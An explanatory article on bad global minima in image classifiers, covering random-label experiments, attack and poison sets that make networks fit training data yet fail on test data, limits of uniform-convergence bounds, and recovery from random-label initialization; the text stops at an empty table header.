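# Bad global minima: neural networks that fit their training data perfectly and fail on new data

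## What is a bad global minimum, and why is it a puzzle that training avoids them?

A bad global minimum is a setting of a neural network's parameters at which the network classifies every training example correctly but does much worse on new examples than it does after ordinary training. Such settings exist in enormous numbers, yet ordinary training almost never ends in one, and researchers have spent about a decade trying to explain why.

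A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, most of which are weights. An image classifier takes in a picture's pixel values and returns a probability for each class, such as "dog" or "airplane". Its prediction is the class with the highest probability. Most of the experiments on bad minima use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. By convention, 50,000 of them form the training set, from which the network learns, and the other 10,000 form the test set, which is not used in training. Training accuracy is the share of training images that the network classifies correctly, and test accuracy is the same share for test images. Random guessing gives about 10%. A network generalizes well if it is nearly as accurate on new images as on the ones it trained on.

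### Training in brief

Training needs a single number that measures how wrong the network currently is. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss, which Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, write as

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)} -\log p_\theta(x,y)$$

$\theta$ stands for all the network's parameters, $n$ for the number of training images, and $p_\theta(x,y)$ for the probability that the network assigns to the correct class $y$ of image $x$. An image adds about 0.1 to the sum if the network gives its correct class a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01.

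Gradient descent lowers this loss in small steps. It starts from random parameters, then repeatedly computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest (the gradient) and moves the parameters in the opposite direction: $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. Computing the gradient over all 50,000 images at every step is slow, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch, often 128 images.

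Practitioners also add momentum, weight decay and data augmentation to SGD. Momentum adds part of the previous steps to the current one, which speeds up training. Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so each step also shrinks every weight slightly. Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of the training images, such as flipped or shifted ones, with their labels unchanged. Weight decay and data augmentation are forms of explicit regularization, meaning additions to training that favour simpler or more stable solutions. SGD without these three additions is called plain SGD.

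A toy example in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows the effect of regularization. A small network learns to recognize shapes such as pluses and circles from only 12 images. Without regularization, it reaches 100% training accuracy and 72.7% accuracy on held-out images. With weight decay, training accuracy is still 100%, but held-out accuracy rises to 84.0%, and with 20 augmented copies of each image it reaches 95.3%. All these networks classify the 12 original images perfectly, so accuracy on those images can't be used to tell which network is best.

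### The definition, and what "minimum" means in it

Write $A_{\text{train}}(\theta)$ and $A_{\text{test}}(\theta)$ for the two accuracies, and $a$ for the test accuracy that ordinary training of the same network on the same data typically reaches. Then $\theta$ is a bad global minimum if

$$A_{\text{train}}(\theta) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad A_{\text{test}}(\theta) \ll a$$

There is no agreed threshold for "much lower". *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (Wu, Zhu and E, 2017) sets aside small differences between solutions and focuses on the difference between networks that recognize handwritten digits with more than 95% test accuracy and networks that do no better than guessing, when both fit the training set perfectly. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2019) refers only to global minima that generalize poorly.

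The definition is based on training accuracy, although "global minimum" properly refers to the lowest value of the loss. Under cross-entropy, a network can have 100% training accuracy and a high loss, because a prediction is correct whenever the right class gets the highest probability, however small the margin. A network that gives the right class 0.12 and each of the nine others about 0.098 is correct on that image, yet its loss there is 2.12, hardly better than the 2.30 of a network that spreads its probability evenly. A low enough loss, however, guarantees 100% training accuracy. If the loss summed over all training images is below $\ln 2$, about 0.69, no single image can contribute as much as $\ln 2$, so each correct class has a probability above one half and every image is correctly classified. Lyu and Li (2019) use this guarantee as their starting point in *Gradient Descent Maximizes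 the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*.

The loss can't go below zero, and no network with finite weights reaches zero, because it would have to give the correct label a probability of exactly 1 on every image. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that when gradient descent trains a linear classifier on perfectly separable data, the loss keeps falling towards zero while the weights grow without limit. Lyu and Li studied the same behaviour in deep networks, and in one run on handwritten digits they brought the training loss below $10^{-800}$.

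Their work also explains why the value of the loss is a poor guide to quality. In the networks they call homogeneous, which include common designs once the constant terms are removed, multiplying all parameters by a positive number $c$ multiplies every output by $c^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. This preserves the ranking of the classes, so the predictions stay the same. Suppose a three-layer network with two classes scores the correct class 1 point above the other, giving a loss of 0.31. Doubling all the parameters raises the gap to 8 points and cuts the loss to 0.0003. Scaling up the parameters can therefore bring the loss of any homogeneous network with zero training error, good or bad, as close to zero as one likes. In practice, researchers call a solution a global minimum when it classifies the whole training set correctly and its remaining loss is negligible.

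### The random-label experiment

The modern form of the puzzle goes back to an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). The researchers replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with one drawn at random from the ten classes, so a picture of a dog might be labeled an airplane, and kept these labels fixed throughout training. They then trained several standard networks on these data using SGD with momentum, without weight decay or data augmentation, and with the same settings they had used for the correct labels.

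| Network | Parameters | Correct labels: training / test accuracy (%) | Random labels: training / test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100.0 / 85.75 | 100.0 / 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100.0 / 76.07 | 99.82 / 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0 / 52.39 | 100.0 / 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100.0 / 50.51 | 99.34 / 10.61 |

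The networks learned the random labels perfectly or almost perfectly. Test accuracy fell to the level of guessing, since random labels contain nothing that carries over to other images. The team was surprised by how easily the networks could be trained on these labels, which took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without any retuning.

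This was a problem for the standard theory of learning, which explained good generalization by the model's limited flexibility. One measure of flexibility, Rademacher complexity, is roughly how well, on average, a family of functions can match random labels. If the family can match any labels, the measure is at its maximum and gives no useful limit on test error. The low training error on random labels is also evidence against the idea that training reaches only a small, simple part of what the network could represent. If that were so, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, the training error should have been high.

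Explicit regularization does not explain the gap either. The small Inception network reached 89.05% on the test set with weight decay and data augmentation, and 85.75% without them. That improvement is useful, but it leaves the gap between 85.75% and 10% unexplained. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, drew the lesson that training performance by itself may be no guide to test performance. When the original team republished the paper as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021), they could list many partial advances, but still no full mathematical account.

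### Why random labels do not yet give a bad minimum

The loss depends on the labels as well as the parameters, and the network with 9.78% test accuracy in the table minimizes the loss for the random labels. Under the correct labels, it would classify only roughly 5,000 of the 50,000 training images correctly and would have a very high loss. It therefore fails the first condition of the definition and is not a bad global minimum.

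Liu and colleagues ask whether all the minima are equally good when the labels are correct, or whether some are much worse than others. With random labels, nobody expects any of them to generalize. The random-label experiment is compatible with either answer, but it establishes that the networks have spare capacity, which leads to a short argument that bad minima exist.

### The existence argument

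We can train a flexible enough network to fit both the correctly labelled training set and a second set of images, each with a deliberately wrong label. The resulting network is a global minimum of the ordinary problem, which uses only the training set, because it classifies every training image correctly. But it is wrong on every image in the second set.

The same step works for the loss. Wu and colleagues minimize a sum $L_{\text{train}} + \gamma L_{\text{wrong}}$, where $\gamma$ is a positive weight. Neither term can be negative, so if the sum is below a small $\varepsilon$, $L_{\text{train}}$ is too. Zhang's team had already mentioned a version of the trick that forces a linear model to fit random labels on the test data.

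How flexible does a network have to be? Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can produce any chosen outputs on $n$ distinct inputs of $d$ numbers each. The construction is easy to follow:

1. Choose a direction that projects each image to a single number, with no two images landing on the same one, and sort the images by that number.
2. Give the network one hidden unit per image. The first unit switches on just before the first image, the second between the first and second images, and so on.
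3. The first image now activates only the first unit, the second image activates the first two, and the $i$-th image the first $i$. Set the first unit's output weight so that the first image comes out right, then the second unit's weight so that the second does, and continue to the end.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. Such a network needs $2 \times 60{,}000 + 3{,}072 = 123{,}072$ weights to be right on all 50,000 training images and wrong on all 10,000 test images. The networks in the table have roughly ten to fourteen times as many, but they are built differently, so the theorem does not cover them directly.

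The argument is sound, but it shows only that a network can fail on one particular list of images. Such a network could in principle have learned 10,000 isolated exceptions and still classify almost every other photograph of a dog correctly. Only an experiment can settle whether the errors extend to images that were in neither set. The argument also doesn't show whether gradient descent would ever arrive at such a network if nobody supplied the wrong labels.

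### The size of the freedom

With ten possible labels for each of 10,000 unseen images, there are $10^{10000}$ ways to label the whole test set, and only one is entirely correct. The two-layer network above can produce any of these labelings while classifying the training set perfectly, so a perfect training fit rules out none of them.

Very few of these labelings are accurate. About $10^{3265}$ of them, or one in $10^{6735}$, are right on at least 8,500 of the 10,000 images, which is roughly the level of the small Inception network. A labeling drawn at random would almost certainly score close to 10%.

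In practice, training avoids bad global minima. Wu and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 from four kinds of random starting parameters, six times each, with no regularization or data augmentation. Training accuracy was 100% every time, and average test accuracy was between 79% and 85% for each kind. A large number of parameters is not enough to produce this result. Huang and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 of 269,722 parameters with a linear model of 298,369. Both fitted the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly, but the neural network reached 92% on the test set and the linear model 49%.

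The count gives every labeling equal weight, but there is no reason training should reach them all equally often. Many different parameter settings produce the same labeling, and some labelings may take up far more of the parameter space than others. The algorithm may also have an implicit bias, a tendency that isn't explicitly built in to reach some zero-training-error networks rather than others. To test these possible explanations, researchers need actual bad minima to compare with the good ones. Can they build bad minima that also fail on images not used in the construction? If training on the correct labels starts from a bad place, such as parameters that fit random labels, does it stay there or escape? And why does training from an ordinary random start avoid bad minima?

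## How do researchers build a network that fits the training set and fails on the test set?

Researchers build such a network by training it on the correctly labelled training set and, at the same time, on a second set with wrong labels. Two groups published versions of this method in 2017, and a third group did in 2019.

### Adding an attack set

Wu and colleagues wanted to compare minima of very different quality, but ordinary training gave them only good ones. They therefore divided the usual training images into a small training set and a much larger "attack set", gave every attack image a wrong label, and minimized

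$$\frac{1}{|S_{\text{train}}|}\sum_{x \in S_{\text{train}}} \ell(f(x;\theta),\,y) \;+\; \gamma\,\frac{1}{|S_{\text{attack}}|}\sum_{x \in S_{\text{attack}}} \ell(f(x;\theta),\,y_{\text{wrong}})$$

Here $f(x;\theta)$ is the network's output for image $x$, $\ell$ is the loss on one image, and $\gamma$ sets how much the average loss on the attack set counts.

They ran this on three collections of images. For handwritten digits (MNIST) and house numbers cropped from street photographs (SVHN), they kept the first 512 training images and used the rest for the attack set. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so its attack set held up to 59,488 wrongly labelled images. Both tasks used a small convolutional network with 3,781 parameters. For CIFAR-10 they used ResNet-32, which has about half a million parameters, with 10,000 correctly labelled images and 40,000 in the attack set. All the networks started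 from a standard random initialization and reached about 100% training accuracy. By changing $\gamma$, the size of the attack set and the optimizer, they obtained minima of widely varying quality, the worst of which did no better than guessing on the test set.

If a network has enough capacity to fit both the training set and the attack set, any positive $\gamma$ leads in principle to the same result, and the damage depends mainly on the number of attack images. If the network lacks that capacity, $\gamma$ determines which set it fits worse. The 3,781-parameter network lacks it when the attack set is large. At 32 bits per parameter, it can store about 121,000 bits, but a random choice among nine wrong labels for each of 59,488 images takes about 189,000 bits. The network can't memorize all these labels, so the attack term stays well above zero. The result is still a bad global minimum, because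 the definition requires a perfect fit only on the 512 training images.

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, used random labels instead of deliberately wrong ones. They trained VGG, another standard convolutional design, on 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images plus a "confusion set" of randomly labelled images, whose size they varied. The networks reached zero error on the combined training data, and their test error rose as the confusion set grew. A random label is correct one time in ten, so a confusion set should do slightly less harm than an attack set of the same size.

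### The poisoned loss

Huang and colleagues changed the second term itself. Their poisoned loss is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1-\beta}{|D_t|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_t} -\log p_\theta(x,y) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{|D_p|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} -\log\left[1-p_\theta(x,y)\right]$$

where $D_t$ is the training set and $D_p$ the poison set. The poison factor $\beta$ is the fraction of each batch that comes from the poison set. It plays the same role as $\gamma$: dividing the whole expression by $1-\beta$ gives the poison term a weight of $\beta/(1-\beta)$, so $\beta = 0.5$ corresponds to $\gamma = 1$.

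The first sum is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is reverse cross-entropy, where $p_\theta(x,y)$ is still the probability of the *correct* class. A poison image adds 4.6 to the second sum if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, but only 0.01 if that probability is 0.01. Gradient descent lowers this sum by moving probability from the correct class to any of the other classes, so the experimenters don't have to choose a false label for each image.

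SVHN is well suited to this experiment because it includes about 531,000 images beyond its training and test sets. Huang's team used these extra images for poisoning and trained ResNet-18 twice, from the same initial weights and with the same settings apart from $\beta$. Both networks classified 100% of the training images correctly, but the ordinary network scored 97.1% on the test set and the poisoned one scored 28.2%. The test images were in neither of the sets used in training, so the poisoned network's errors extended beyond the images used to poison it.

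In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) repeated the construction on 6,000 MNIST images and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They again obtained networks that fit the correct labels and generalize poorly, and used these networks to measure basin volumes.

### How one boundary becomes many islands

The poison images come from the same source as the training images, so no general rule separates the two sets. To classify the training images correctly and the poison images incorrectly, a network has to tell individual images apart. A small example shows how this affects the decision boundary, the border between the regions that the network assigns to different classes.

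Suppose the inputs are numbers from 0 to 10, and the correct class is blue below 5 and red above it. The training set has blue points at 1 and 3 and red points at 7 and 9. A network trained on these points will typically put one boundary near 5, so it will classify almost every input correctly.

The poison set adds points at 2, 4, 6 and 8. With only two classes, lowering the probability of the correct class raises that of the other, so the points at 2 and 4 are in effect labelled red, and those at 6 and 8 blue. If the network starts out 99% sure that the point at 2 is blue, that point contributes 4.6 to the poison sum, while the training points at 1 and 3 contribute almost nothing to the training sum. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the total by turning the area around 2 red. It can't extend the red area as far as 1 or 3, because the loss at those points would then rise steeply. The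 result is a red strip with one boundary between 1 and 2 and another between 2 and 3.

The same thing happens around the other poison points. From left to right, the network now labels the line blue, red, blue, red, blue, red, blue, red, with seven boundaries instead of one. If each boundary lies halfway between its neighbours, the network is right on exactly half of the line and still correct on all four training points. Moving the poison points closer to the training points makes the network wrong on more of the line. If we place a poison point 0.1 away on each side of every training point, the network is right only in an interval 0.1 wide around each training point, which adds up to 0.4 of the 10 units, or 4%.

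The example also explains why a larger poison set is more harmful. Suppose a classifier gives each new input the label of the nearest training point, and its training set has $n$ correctly labelled points and $m$ wrongly labelled ones from the same source. Each of the $n+m$ points is equally likely to be the nearest, so the nearest point is correctly labelled with probability $n/(n+m)$. For 10,000 correct and 40,000 wrong labels, that is 20%. Neural networks do not simply copy the nearest example, so this calculation does not predict their accuracy, but Neyshabur's team also found that larger poison sets did more harm.

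Huang and colleagues saw the islands directly in a two-class problem, the swiss roll, whose points lie along a spiral in a plane. They trained a six-layer network normally and again with poison. The ordinary network's boundary stayed well away from the training points. In the poisoned network, nearly every training point lay close to a boundary, either on a small island of its own class or at the tip of a "peninsula" reaching into the other class's area. In networks with intermediate damage, each class's area extended partway into the other's, while training accuracy remained above 99.5%.

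Networks that predict a number instead of a class can also fit their training data and fail on new data. Wu and colleagues fitted a 12-layer network with about 18,000 parameters to five noisy points from a cubic curve. Ordinary training produced a simple curve close to the true one, while training with attack points produced a far more complicated curve through the same five points.

### What the constructions prove

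Bad global minima therefore exist for standard networks on standard image collections, and they can also lie close to the path of ordinary training. On the swiss roll, Huang's team recorded the network's parameters after every tenth epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training set) and started poisoned training from each recorded point. Each time, they found a nearby minimum with almost perfect training accuracy and a test accuracy below 53%, where guessing gives 50%. The ordinary run passed all of these minima and ended at 98.5% test accuracy. This counts against the idea that networks generalize because bad minima lie far from where training starts. But the evidence on distance is limited, because it comes from a small two-dimensional problem and the team displayed it with t-SNE, a method of drawing high-dimensional points in a plane that preserves neighbourhoods better than distances.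 For SVHN, the shared initial weights show only that training can reach both kinds of minimum from the same starting point.

The wrong labels in all of these experiments push the network toward a bad minimum throughout training, so the experiments don't show that training on the correct labels alone would end in one. Liu and colleagues used random labels only to prepare the starting point and then trained on the correct labels alone, so their experiment tests whether gradient descent itself ends in a bad minimum.

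A theorem about *all* networks that fit the training set still applies to poisoned ones, because it doesn't depend on how a network was obtained.

### The consequence for generalization bounds

Theorems of this kind are the main product of statistical learning theory, and most of them rely on uniform convergence. Write $L_D(h)$ for the error rate of a classifier $h$ on the whole source of data $D$, and $\hat L_S(h)$ for its error rate on a sample $S$ of $m$ examples. A uniform convergence bound for a class of classifiers $H$ is a number $B$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random draw of $S$,

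$$|L_D(h) - \hat L_S(h)| \le B \quad \text{for every } h \in H \text{ at once.}$$

Such a bound is useful because it covers whichever classifier training selects. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* explains that if $B$ is small, picking the classifier with the lowest training error is enough, because its true error will be close to the best available.

Now let $H$ contain every function that ResNet-18 can compute, and let $S$ be the SVHN training set. The poisoned network belongs to $H$ and has zero training error and 71.8% test error, so $B$ must be at least about 0.718. The ordinary network also belongs to $H$, so the theorem can't guarantee it an error below about 71.8%, roughly 25 times its actual error of 2.9%. Better mathematics can't close this gap as long as the bound covers every zero-training-error network of that design. A stronger poisoning could produce a worse network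 and raise the minimum value of $B$ further.

With enough data, a network that fits the training set would also do well on the test set. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* states the central theorem, that uniform convergence holds exactly when the class has finite capacity and is stronger when the capacity is smaller. A network of fixed size has finite capacity. But *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) calls the theorem's requirements too strict for networks with very many parameters, and the poisoned ResNet-18 is an example.

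The natural remedy is to shrink $H$ by excluding networks that training never produces. Neyshabur and colleagues describe one way to do this, which is to choose a measure of complexity and prove a bound only for networks below some level of it. One such measure is the size of the weights relative to the margin, the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest other score. In their confusion-set experiment, weight norms could predict which networks would generalize worse, so a cap on the norm might exclude the worst ones. Many researchers developed similar bounds over the next two years.

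### When every network in the class is good

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argued in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that this remedy can fail even if the class contains only good networks.

Researchers trained five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer on $m$ MNIST images, for various values of $m$, and stopped each run when 99% of the images had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell as $1/m^{0.43}$. Two published bounds that depend on weight norms grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$, because more data moved the weights further from their starting values. With ten times as many images, test error falls to about 37% of its previous value, while the bounds grow by a factor of at least about 4.8. An older bound based on network size, of order $dh/\sqrt{m}$ for depth $d$ and width $h$, shrinks with more data. But for this network and 60,000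 images it is about 21, ignoring constants, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

These runs used one image per step, and the norm-based bounds behave better with larger batches. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) finds no strong evidence for one possible cause, that the margins are unusual only around the training points.

A bound that grows with the data might just be a poor bound, so Nagarajan and Kolter looked for the best one possible. Let $h_S$ be the classifier that the algorithm learns from the training set $S$. Choose a collection $\mathcal{S}_\delta$ of training sets with total probability at least $1-\delta$, and let $H_\delta$ contain only the classifiers learned from them. The tightest uniform convergence bound is then

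$$\epsilon_{\text{unif-alg}} = \sup_{S \in \mathcal{S}_\delta}\; \sup_{h \in H_\delta} \left|L_D(h) - \hat L_S(h)\right|$$

for whichever choice of $\mathcal{S}_\delta$ makes it smallest. The formula pairs every classifier with every sample, so it includes the error of a classifier learned from one training set on a *different* sample.

Their main example is a linear classifier. Each input has two parts. The first, $x_1 = 2yu$, carries the label $y = \pm 1$ along a fixed vector $u$ of length $1/\sqrt{m}$. The second, $x_2$, is random Gaussian noise in $D$ dimensions, with variance $32/D$ in each. Starting from zero weights, one gradient step of size 1 for each example gives

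$$w_1 = 2mu, \qquad w_2 = \sum_i y^{(i)} x_2^{(i)}.$$

So $w_1$ points in the right direction, and $w_2$ is the accumulated noise of the training set. The classifier predicts the sign of $w_1 \cdot x_1 + w_2 \cdot x_2$, so it is correct when this total multiplied by $y$ is positive. With $m = 1{,}000$ training examples and $D = 1{,}024{,}000$ noise dimensions, the total multiplied by $y$ is as follows:

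| Input | Contribution of $w_1$ | Contribution of $w_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The 4 is $2mu \cdot 2u = 4m\lVert u\rVert^2$. The 32 comes from each training example's own noise vector, which is part of $w_2$ and has a squared length of about 32. The noise in a new example is independent of $w_2$, so it contributes only a random term with a standard deviation of $32\sqrt{m/D} = 1$. This term outweighs the 4 in about three of every 100,000 new examples, which makes this an excellent classifier by any ordinary standard.

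Uniform convergence fails because of the result in the bottom row of the table. Suppose we reverse the noise in every example of a training set $S$, keep the labels, and call the result $S'$. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so $S'$ is exactly as probable a sample as $S$, but $h_S$ misclassifies every example in it. $\mathcal{S}_\delta$ can't leave out all such samples, because it may omit at most a fraction $\delta$ of the probability and must be the same set for all classifiers. A random $S$ falls outside $\mathcal{S}_\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$, and so does its partner $S'$. For $\delta$ up to one quarter, both are therefore inside at least half the time. In nearly all those cases $h_S$ has a true error below some tiny $\epsilon$ and an error of 1 on $S'$, so the bound is at least $1-\epsilon$, which guarantees practically nothing even though these classifiers are close to perfect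 on new data.

The second example is a neural network trained in the usual way. The two classes lie on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1 and a common centre. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on training sets of about 4,000 to 65,000 points, and test error fell steadily as the training set grew. They then moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The new set was as likely to be drawn as the original, but the network misclassified every point in it. Plots show that the network's boundary bulges past the other sphere near a training point, so the nearest point of the opposite class ends up on the wrong side. These bulges resemble the islands in a poisoned network, but nobody created them deliberately. They take up so little of the space that a random test point almost never lands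 in one.

Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD generally finds networks that are simple on a large scale and irregular on a very small one. Their evidence is suggestive at best, since they designed the linear example for this purpose and the sphere data are artificial. They also leave open whether uniform convergence could work for networks trained with explicit regularization, such as weight decay.

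### Replies to Nagarajan and Kolter

One objection is that the definition uses an absolute value, whereas someone who relies on a classifier needs to know that its true error is not much *higher* than its training error. On the reversed sample $S'$, the true error is far lower than the error on the sample, almost zero compared with 100%. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that no such result is possible for one-sided bounds, which limit only $L_D(h) - \hat L_S(h)$. If every classifier in $H_\delta$ has a true error of at most $\epsilon$, this difference can't exceed $\epsilon$ on any sample, because $\hat L_S(h)$ is never negative.

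Nagarajan and Kolter had conceded this point in their paper, but replied that existing techniques bound the two-sided gap and are hard to convert to one-sided bounds. According to their analysis, even PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous in these examples. Those bounds are usually one-sided and concern the average error of classifiers drawn at random from a chosen distribution. The short argument above does not help to construct a bound either, since it assumes that the true errors are small. One-sided bounds also do not work in every case, since *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* cites an example of high-dimensional linear regression in which learning succeeds although even one-sided uniform convergence fails.

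Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, kept the tool and applied it to a different classifier. They replace the learned classifier $\hat h$ with a related surrogate $\tilde h$ that is easier to analyse. The true error then splits into three parts:

$$L_D(\hat h) = \underbrace{L_D(\hat h) - L_D(\tilde h)}_{\text{cost of the replacement}} + \underbrace{L_D(\tilde h) - \hat L_S(\tilde h)}_{\text{uniform convergence}} + \hat L_S(\tilde h)$$

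In the linear example, the obvious surrogate is the same classifier with $w_2$ set to zero. It makes no training errors, and it has so few weights that uniform convergence gives a good bound for it. Removing the noise term also rarely changes an answer on new data. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this simplified classifier and objected that a bound for it would not fully explain why the original generalizes. Negrea and colleagues address this objection by bounding the original's error in terms of surrogates. The theorem still holds, since the surrogate belongs to a class with small uniform error and the original does not. But its implications are more limited, because uniform convergence can still help explain generalization if a separate argument shows that the irregular part of the classifier is harmless. In deep networks trained on photographs, that part is hard to identify because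 it isn't marked out in advance, as $w_2$ is here.

Some researchers instead use algorithmic stability, an approach Nagarajan and Kolter themselves suggested, which measures how much the learned classifier changes when one training example changes. Stability bounds don't have to cover a whole class of networks, so the existence of poisoned networks doesn't undermine them. But *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) observes that the usual stability bounds can also be too loose to be informative for large models that fit their data perfectly, and that stability may not explain every case in which such models generalize.

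A worst-case guarantee can also be restricted to certain perfect fits. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) proves an error bound that holds, with high probability, for every *minimum-norm* interpolator, a set of weights that fits the data exactly and is as small as possible in a chosen norm. The bound doesn't cover a poisoned solution with larger weights, so that solution's errors don't weaken it. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) studies perfect fits drawn at random instead of the worst case, so bad fits matter only in proportion to how common they are.

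## Does gradient descent recover after a network has been trained on random labels?

A network trained with plain SGD recovers only partly. A ResNet-18 that first learns random labels for the CIFAR-10 images and then trains on the correct ones reaches 100% training accuracy but only 56% test accuracy, compared with 85% from an ordinary random start. If the second round also uses momentum, weight decay and data augmentation, the network recovers completely. Liu and colleagues found both results, but their reviewers disputed the cause of the recovery, which may be regularization or just larger steps.

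### Preparing a bad start without the correct labels

There is an easy way to make SGD end in a bad minimum, which is to start it in one. At the weights of a poisoned network the training loss is already close to zero, so training on the correct labels has almost nothing left to correct. Liu and colleagues wanted a start that does not already fit the correct labels, so they prepared it from the images alone:

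1. Make $R$ copies of every training image. In each copy, set a random $N$% of the pixels to zero.
2. Give every copy its own label, drawn uniformly at random from the classes.
3. Train the network on these copies from an ordinary random start, using plain SGD, until it reaches 100% accuracy. If the network can't get that far, train until it stops improving.

The weights at the end of this phase are the random-label start, which Liu and colleagues call an adversarial initialization. In the second phase, the network trains on the original images with their correct labels.

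The copies make this harsher than the random-label experiment of Zhang's team, in which each image had one fixed label. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels. With $N = 10$, each copy loses about 102 of them, and two copies of the same picture differ in about 184 pixels but have different labels nine times out of ten. To fit both, the network must respond to the small differences between the copies and ignore nearly everything they share, including the dog or airplane in the picture. When Liu and colleagues varied $R$ on CIFAR-10, more copies lowered the final test accuracy under plain SGD, quickly at first and then more slowly. They did not try very large values because the computation needed for the first phase grows in proportion to $R$.

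They ran the second phase both with plain SGD and with SGD plus momentum, weight decay and data augmentation by random crops and flips. On CIFAR-10, the learning rate was 0.1 for 150 epochs, 0.01 for the next 100 and 0.001 for the last 100. They used only standard schedules like this one because an enormous learning rate for a few steps might push plain SGD out of a bad start.

Liu and colleagues tested four standard convolutional networks (VGG16, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-40) on four image datasets: CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes; CINIC-10, which has 90,000 training and 90,000 test images; and a restricted version of ImageNet, with about 123,000 training images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They repeated each of the 16 combinations with five random seeds.

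### The same effect in two dimensions

The effect is visible in a toy example. The data are two well-separated clouds of 50 points in a plane, one for each class, and the network has two layers of 100 hidden units.

When trained on the correct labels from a random start, SGD reached a boundary between the two clouds of points that was nearly as far as possible from both. On random labels, it reached an extremely complicated boundary that passed very close to many points. Liu and colleagues then trained that second network on the correct labels. Every point ended up on the correct side, but the boundary was still far more complicated than the task requires and still passed close to some of the points.

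They also repeated the switch with weight decay and with extra copies of each point, each shifted slightly at random. This time the network moved away from its bad starting point and reached a decision boundary like the one from a random start.

### Test accuracy after the switch to correct labels

The pattern was the same on real images. Starting from weights trained on random labels, plain SGD fitted the correct labels perfectly for nearly every combination of network and dataset, in about as many epochs as from a random initialization. The exception was DenseNet-40, whose training accuracy stayed slightly below 100% on some datasets regardless of the starting point. Test accuracy, however, levelled off well below its usual value, by up to 40% on CIFAR-100, with the smallest drop for DenseNet-40.

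Liu and colleagues also tested every combination of the three additions for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% every time.

| Added to plain SGD | Test accuracy from a random start (%) | Test accuracy from the random-label start (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| Data augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| Weight decay | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| Momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7 | 94.2 |
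| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Weight decay and momentum | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| All three | 95.3 | 95.3 |

Even plain SGD recovers 46 of the 75 percentage points of test accuracy that separate guessing from ordinary training. The final network has learned something general about dogs and airplanes, but much less than it could have.

The momentum row does not fit the paper's description of the table. According to the paper, any one addition lets SGD largely escape the bad start, but two are needed to reach the same accuracy as from a random start. With momentum alone, the accuracy gap between the two starts is only 0.2 points, about the size of the variation between runs. The gap is larger for augmentation with weight decay (0.5) and augmentation with momentum (0.7), yet both are full recoveries by the paper's description.

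Momentum came closest to a full recovery of any single addition, and it was the only one that is not explicit regularization. This fits poorly with the claim that regularization rescues the network. Momentum does, however, make the steps larger. Each step keeps 0.9 of the previous one, so if the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the steps grow to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ times their original size.

With weight decay alone, the outcome depended heavily on the seed. The five runs averaged 83.2% with a spread of 3.7 points, compared with a spread of less than 0.1 points from a random start.

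### How far the weights moved

Liu and colleagues also measured how far each network travelled during training. They define the distance from starting weights $W_1$ to final weights $W_2$ as

$$d(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 - W_2\rVert_F}{\lVert W_2\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. On CIFAR-10 the averages over five runs were as follows:

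| Network | Plain SGD, random start | Plain SGD, random-label start | All three additions, random start | All three additions, random-label start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
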